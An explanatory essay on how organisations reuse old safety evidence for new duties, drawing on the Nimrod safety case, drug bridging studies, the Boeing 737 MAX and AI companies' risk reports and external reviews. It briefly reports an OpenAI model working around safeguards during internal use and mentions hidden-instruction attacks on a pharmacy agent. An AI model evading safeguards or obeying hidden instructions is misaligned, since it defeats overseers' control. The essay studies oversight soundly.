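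Familiar terms also cause trouble because they can mean different things. A "risk assessment" may concern the money a bank could lose, the injuries a scanner could cause, or the chance that an AI model helps someone build a weapon. "Monitoring" may mean software that stops an AI agent in the middle of a task, or an employee who reads a few logs the following month. Readers naturally assume the meaning they know from their own work, and the heading gives them no reason to doubt it. They would do better to ask who looks at what, how often, and what that person can do about a problem.

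Sometimes outsiders can't read the evidence at all. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. This excluded the RAF's crews and mechanics, who knew the aircraft better than the people who had written about it.

### Did the new duty change anything?

An outsider can overcome much of this difficulty by asking whether the new duty changed any test, threshold or decision. For example, a bank might start comparing its credit model's predictions between groups of applicants. A device maker might raise the detection rate required before a product's release. A developer might delay a model, restrict its use or fix a problem it would otherwise have left alone.

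The Nimrod safety case fails this test on the most important hazard, H73. The safety case could have led the MOD to install fire protection, repair the insulation or stop crews from using the pipe in flight. Instead, H73 was reclassified from "Open" to "Tolerable", and XV230 kept flying with the same hazard.

A company that didn't change its tests may already have met the new duty. Suppose 100 companies face a new requirement and 30 already satisfy it. Of the other 70, half add the missing test and half file their old tests under a new heading. An outsider sees 65 companies with unchanged tests, 35 of which have a gap. The outsider should ask all 65 why their old tests were enough. Companies that can answer are reusing their evidence, and the rest are relabelling it. Anthropic describes its compliance framework as largely an evolution of earlier practice, which is compatible with either,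 so the outsider should ask Anthropic the same question.

Changes can mislead too, because a company can add a trivial test just to have one to point to. A good follow-up question is what result would have changed the decision. The new test was only for show if no score on it would have delayed the release.

Companies often prepare for a law before it takes effect. Work on the Nimrod safety case, for example, began 17 months before the regulations required one. An outsider who only compares a company's practice just before and just after the law takes effect may therefore miss real improvements made earlier. A better baseline is the company's practice before it expected the law.

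### When paperwork gains substance

After the accident, the MOD seems to have done more than produce better-looking safety cases. If safety cases existed mainly to reassure outsiders, one would expect it to have changed little else. Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. He wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable" when people use them properly, and to bring the work back from contractors.

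The Military Aviation Authority's current manual makes a named role responsible for each safety case. Once the aircraft enters service, that responsibility passes to the person in charge of the flying. If two organisations fly the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each needs its own safety case. They may share evidence, but each must argue that the evidence applies to its own flying. Someone free of commercial or rank pressure must check the result. Those rules would have made it much harder to rely on 30 years of safe flying without asking what kind of flying it was.

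This is evidence that the rules improved, but only indirect evidence that aircraft became safer. Haddon-Cave praised the authority warmly in 2013, but it was carrying out his own recommendations. Earlier criticism of safety cases had not been enough on its own. The Ladbroke Grove inquiry heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases, and its reports began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started.

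AI companies' safety policies have also gained some force. When they were voluntary, a sceptic could have dismissed them as public relations. After SB 53 took effect, OpenAI had to answer the Midas Project's complaint by publicly explaining what its promise meant.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book about civil rights law, raises the question of when symbolic structures might become effective. The British and Californian cases suggest one condition, which is that someone outside the organisation can compare a specific promise with what the organisation did and has the power to act on the difference. Britain created a new regulator to do this for military aircraft, while California left it to the Attorney General.

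## How to reuse evidence without hiding the gaps

An outsider can compare a company's promises with its conduct only if the company shows which of its evidence is old and why that evidence still applies. Drug regulators, aircraft engineers and software engineers have worked out several ways to show this, and they all start from the view that reuse is usually a good idea. Testers are scarce, and repeating a settled test takes time they could use to examine a new risk. Keeping the same test for years also lets a company see whether its product is getting better or worse. In medicine, repeating a trial may also mean giving some patients a placebo to answer a question that an earlier trial already answered.

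### Bridging studies

Drug companies that had tested a medicine in one region often had to repeat the trials to sell it in another. In 1998 the International Conference on Harmonisation, which brought together regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States, agreed a guideline to reduce this duplication. The guideline, *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (E5), lets a regulator accept foreign trials once the company has dealt with the differences between the regions, if necessary by running a *bridging study*, a smaller study in the new region.

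The regulator first checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards, because a bridging study can't make up for a bad trial. The company then considers how sensitive the drug is to differences in patients, such as genes and body weight, and in their surroundings, such as diet and medical practice. A drug with a wide range of safe doses may need no further study. For other drugs, the company may have to measure the effect on the body at several doses, or run a full controlled trial if doctors in the new region treat the disease differently.

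Suppose a blood pressure drug cut strokes by 30% in foreign trials. A company would need a four-year trial of about 7,000 patients to show the same reduction in a country where 4% of untreated patients would have a stroke within four years. A bridging study could instead give 240 people a placebo or one of three doses for eight weeks and measure their blood pressure. If each dose lowers pressure by about as much as it did abroad, the regulator has a good reason to accept the foreign result on strokes. If half the foreign dose lowers pressure as much as the full dose did abroad, the company may be able to sell the drug at that lower dose. If the drug barely lowers pressure, the company needs a new trial.

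The bridging study saves so much because it measures blood pressure instead of counting strokes. The company therefore has to defend separately the assumption that the two are linked in the same way in both regions. The result is also imprecise, because with 60 people per group and typical variation between patients, the margin of error on a 12-point fall would be more than 5 points.

Small studies of this kind do find important differences. The American prescribing information for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, reports median blood levels about twice as high in Asian people as in a white comparison group, and recommends a lower starting dose for Asian patients.

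AI evaluators already do something similar. For Mythos 5.1, METR combined what it knew about earlier models with a few new tests, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. A few tests can connect an old result to a new model if they target the ways the new model is most likely to differ.

### Tracing in both directions

Engineers who build safety-critical software link each requirement to the tests that check it, and each test back to the requirements it supports. A requirement mapping of the kind used for the EU's AI Act contains the first set of links but often lacks the second. A company could build both as follows:

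1. Split the duty into rows until each one names a single harm, a group of people and a way of reaching the system.
2. Write down what result would satisfy each row, before looking at any existing test.
3. Link the tests that could produce that result, with their dates and the versions they examined.
4. Go through the tests and list every row that cites each one, along with the test's original purpose.
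5. Leave a cell empty if no test belongs there, and record who will fill it, by when, and what restriction applies until then.

Step 4 may show that a file with evidence in every row depends heavily on one test. If nine of twelve rows cite the same test, one mistake in that test undermines all nine. The company may also find a test that no row needs. The test could be an old habit, or someone may once have seen a risk that the new duty doesn't cover, so the company should find out which before dropping it.

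Experimental evidence gives some support for keeping such links. In 2015 the software researchers Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed reported an experiment in which 71 people did maintenance tasks on real programs. With links from requirements to code, people worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. This shows that links help people find what they are looking for, which isn't quite the same as noticing that a test is missing.

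A trace can show missing evidence as an empty cell only if someone thought to include the row. Anthropic has filters that should stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. In February 2026, while the filters were still not running there, Anthropic published a risk report that, as the company later put it, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

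A trace with rows for the public app and the developer interface would have looked complete, no matter how carefully Anthropic had tested the filters. So the safety team shouldn't list the rows from memory alone. A company could take the list from the system that issues accounts and access keys, which ought to include every route to a model, even those nobody considers risky.

Anthropic later had a model search all the messages people had sent through these platforms, and it flagged 1,197 conversations. After the company excluded those from its own teams and from deliberate safety tests, 62 remained, and staff who read them found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about the past, but Anthropic also wrote that finding this gap made it think undiscovered problems of the same kind were more likely.

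### Assumptions that can expire

A trace links a test to a duty at one moment, and that link can later become invalid even if no one edits the file. An assumption register records what must stay true for an old result to count. Each entry names the assumption, the results that depend on it, the event that would void them, and the person who watches for that event. If the event happens, the results stop counting until someone reviews them again.

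An entry for Anthropic's filters might have read "the filters run on all traffic", and would have become void if any route bypassed them. Daily log checks would not have revealed a bypass, because the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging. A better check would be to send every route a harmless test message each day that the filters should block, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back.

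Parts of this method already appear in AI companies' documents. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of two models also applied to future models within a specified scope. A model outside that scope would need a new argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also commits the company to keep safeguards as described in its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes.

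That promise can leave readers relying on an expired assumption for months, because Anthropic generally reports such changes in its next risk report, and the reports are three to six months apart. In its August report, Anthropic corrected its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to low. Companies rarely publish corrections like this, and Anthropic was right to do so. A public register with dated entries would have let it make the correction as soon as it understood the gap.

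### Difference analysis and the Boeing 737 MAX

In a *difference analysis*, engineers examine only what has changed since the last full evaluation. The baseline should be the version that was fully tested, even if later versions exist. The engineers list every change since then, including changes to users and surroundings, and work out which old results each change could affect. They repeat those tests and run a few tests of the complete product to catch effects that nobody predicted. If the design changes again before release, they have to reopen the analysis. The FDA's change control plans apply the same idea to changes that a manufacturer can specify in advance.

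Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when engineers change a design and the analysis doesn't keep up. The first 737 received its certificate in 1967. American rules allow a manufacturer to certify a new version as a change to an approved design, and to keep meeting some older requirements in areas the change doesn't affect. Boeing certified the MAX this way in 2017. MAX crashes off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

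The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the first design, MCAS could act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when there was both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high load on the aircraft. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.

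In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the load is normal, so it removed the load condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit. One faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, and if the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could act again seconds later. This happened on both accident flights.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that a crew should be able to handle. Under the certification guidance, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. No single sensor is reliable enough to meet the catastrophic limit, so the rating determined whether one sensor was acceptable.

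After the accidents, aviation authorities from nine countries and the European Union examined the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review. They reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that engineers had not consistently updated the safety and hazard assessments as MCAS changed, and that Boeing's documents did not present MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as one complete function. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the 2016 redesign. The FAA's test pilots and flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

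MCAS was new, so it was on the list of differences from the start, but listing it was not enough because the analysis described a weaker function than the one Boeing built. The reviewers recommended that authorities evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft. A system that looks tolerable on its own may be dangerous when the faulty sensor that triggers it also sets off several warnings.

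The US National Transportation Safety Board found this problem in Boeing's tests in its 2019 recommendation report on the assumptions behind the safety assessment. Boeing had simulated an unwanted activation but not the sensor fault that could cause one, so the test pilots didn't face the stall warning and disagreeing instruments that the accident crews faced.

An assumption register might have helped here. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. If the engineers had written "void if a test pilot takes longer than four seconds" beside the assumption, that session would have voided it more than four years before certification. They would still have had to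 act on the entry, which a company under commercial pressure can ignore as easily as a pilot's report.

The case shows that difference analysis needs a rule for reopening it, and that the people who approve the product need to see the latest version. It doesn't show that the method is bad. Aircraft makers change approved designs constantly, and retesting every bolt after each change would leave less time for the changes that matter.

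### Safety cases

The methods so far sort evidence and keep it current, but even a long file of valid results may not show that a product is safe. In a safety case, the organisation has to argue that the evidence does show this. It states one claim, such as "this model is safe enough for our own staff to use until March", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. It also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, which makes it visible when an old result has only been relabelled to meet a new obligation.

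One of the smaller claims should be that the list of dangers is complete. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report resembles a safety case in its treatment of misaligned models, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. The seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the ways harm could occur. A critic who finds a missing danger can then dispute a claim the company has put in writing.

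Dividing the argument into separate claims also shows how doubts accumulate. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the conclusion is only 77% likely. A reader who judges each claim separately may find all five convincing and overlook their combined uncertainty.

The safety case format guarantees very little, as the Nimrod safety case showed, so AI companies that adopt it deserve credit mainly for what they put in it. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for them. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and the investigation of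 incidents in which a model misbehaves.

By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company now requires a review before each move to the next stage. The first review would address a gap in laws that take effect only at release, since someone has to justify the model's safety while it is still inside the company.

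Staged reviews make sense because each stage can reveal what the last round of tests missed. In July, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after the model worked around safeguards in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't caught. The company built new evaluations from those incidents. This is evidence for watching a model closely at each stage, but it doesn't show that a written safety case would have predicted the failures. OpenAI's promise will be easier to judge once outsiders can read a completed safety case and see whether a review has ever stopped a model.

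### What outside reviewers have found

The most direct evidence that any of these methods finds gaps in AI companies' files comes from outside review. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

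METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

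METR agreed with the conclusion about automated R&D in Anthropic's risk report, but its more useful finding was that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, but in the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers still didn't think the support was adequate. A reader who knew only that METR had agreed would miss this problem. A relabelled test can mislead in the same way. If the conclusion drawn from it happens to be true, nothing goes wrong, and the company learns that weak evidence is good enough.

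METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR accepted that the risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

How much a review can find depends on its terms, which have varied a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can test its reasoning, but they could not have discovered that a filter wasn't running on a platform the report didn't mention.

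For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had much more access and could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is a good way to handle secrecy, because readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

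Anthropic's current policy sets out what a full external review should involve. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and have 30 days to comment publicly. They address whether the information is adequate and the reasoning sound, where they disagree, and how to reduce the risk further. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, must approve them. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

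These terms are strong, but they are mandatory only when the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model that crossed only the threshold for biological weapons wouldn't trigger the requirement. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold, and METR has already disagreed with it on this kind of question. The Trust can request a review at any time, though The Next Web reported in August that it had not yet done so. Anthropic describes the whole practice as an experiment.

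The policy also provides for an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That check excludes "substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that a risk report appeared on time and went to the right people without assessing the report's quality.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November, announces a pilot that will give Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce closer access by having them work in a secure environment at the company. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Reviewers inside the company should be better able to find a missing test, since they can ask staff what happens on systems that nobody has written about. So far OpenAI has only announced the pilot, and the first published findings will show how freely the assessors can describe what they see.

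Companies can also get some criticism quickly by asking a model to review a draft. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft August report left anything out. In 24 minutes the model identified a section that was more reassuring than the full record supported, and an important incident that Anthropic had redacted completely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. Because the model was assessing a report partly about itself, its approval would have been weak evidence that the report was complete, but its objections were useful because staff could check them against the record.

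### Five new duties and one old file

A hypothetical company runs an AI agent that reorders repeat prescriptions for 200 pharmacies, using a language model rented from a supplier. A new rule imposes five duties on the company, so it reviews its old tests to see what evidence it already has.

| New duty | Old evidence | What remains open | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the medicine or dose wrong in at most 1 order in 1,000 | 10,000 recent orders replayed on the current version, with 2 errors | Nothing, until the agent changes | Sufficient |
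| Misunderstand at most 5% of messages in Spanish | 2,000 messages in English, with 1% misunderstood | Whether the agent does worse in Spanish | Sufficient with a bridging test |
| Have a pharmacist see 90% of urgent messages within 10 minutes | 500 urgent messages, of which the agent flagged 99% | Whether anyone reads the flag in time | Sufficient with a bridging test |
| Demonstrate every quarter that staff can stop the agent everywhere within five minutes | Quarterly drills with the same switch, the slowest taking three minutes | Nothing, until the switch or the network changes | Sufficient |
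| Prevent instructions hidden in a message from changing an order | A yearly test for break-ins to the company's servers | Everything | Empty |

The first row satisfies all five premises for reusing an old result, including precision. With 2 errors in 10,000 orders, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.06% at 95% confidence, which is below the limit of 0.1%. The company drew the orders at random from the pharmacies it serves now, so the conditions match too.

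For the second row, the company collects 400 real messages in Spanish and decides in advance to accept at most 12 misunderstandings. If it stays within that limit, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Even 13 would be too many for that conclusion, and the company would have to improve the agent or collect more messages. The English test shows that the agent works well in general, so this small study is worth trying before a larger one.

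The third row needs a different kind of test, because the old one stopped when the agent raised a flag. The company sends 60 unannounced urgent messages to randomly chosen pharmacies, some of them at night. If none is late, the rate of late responses is probably below 5%. Even with pessimistic figures for both this test and the earlier one on flagging, pharmacists would see about 93% of urgent messages in time.

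The break-in test doesn't cover the last row, though it may look as if it does because it has "security" in its title, an outside firm ran it, and the company passed. An attacker who hides an instruction in an ordinary message doesn't need to break into a server. The company therefore leaves the cell empty and gives an engineer six weeks to build a test. In the meantime, a pharmacist approves every order that changes a medicine, dose or delivery address. If that applies to 4% of 5,000 daily orders and each approval takes a minute, the approvals take a little over three hours a day across all 200 pharmacies.

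The company may worry that leaving a cell empty where it lacks evidence will look worse than a competitor's full table. Regulators can reduce this worry by treating a declared gap, with a restriction in place, much more leniently than a filled cell that turns out to have no supporting evidence. If they penalise both equally, companies will learn to fill every cell even when they lack the evidence.

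Two months later the supplier updates the language model. The register lists such an update as voiding the results in the first three rows, so the company replays the 10,000 orders, the 400 messages in Spanish and the 500 urgent messages. It doesn't repeat the 60 unannounced messages, because they measured how quickly pharmacists respond to a flag, and the pharmacists haven't changed.
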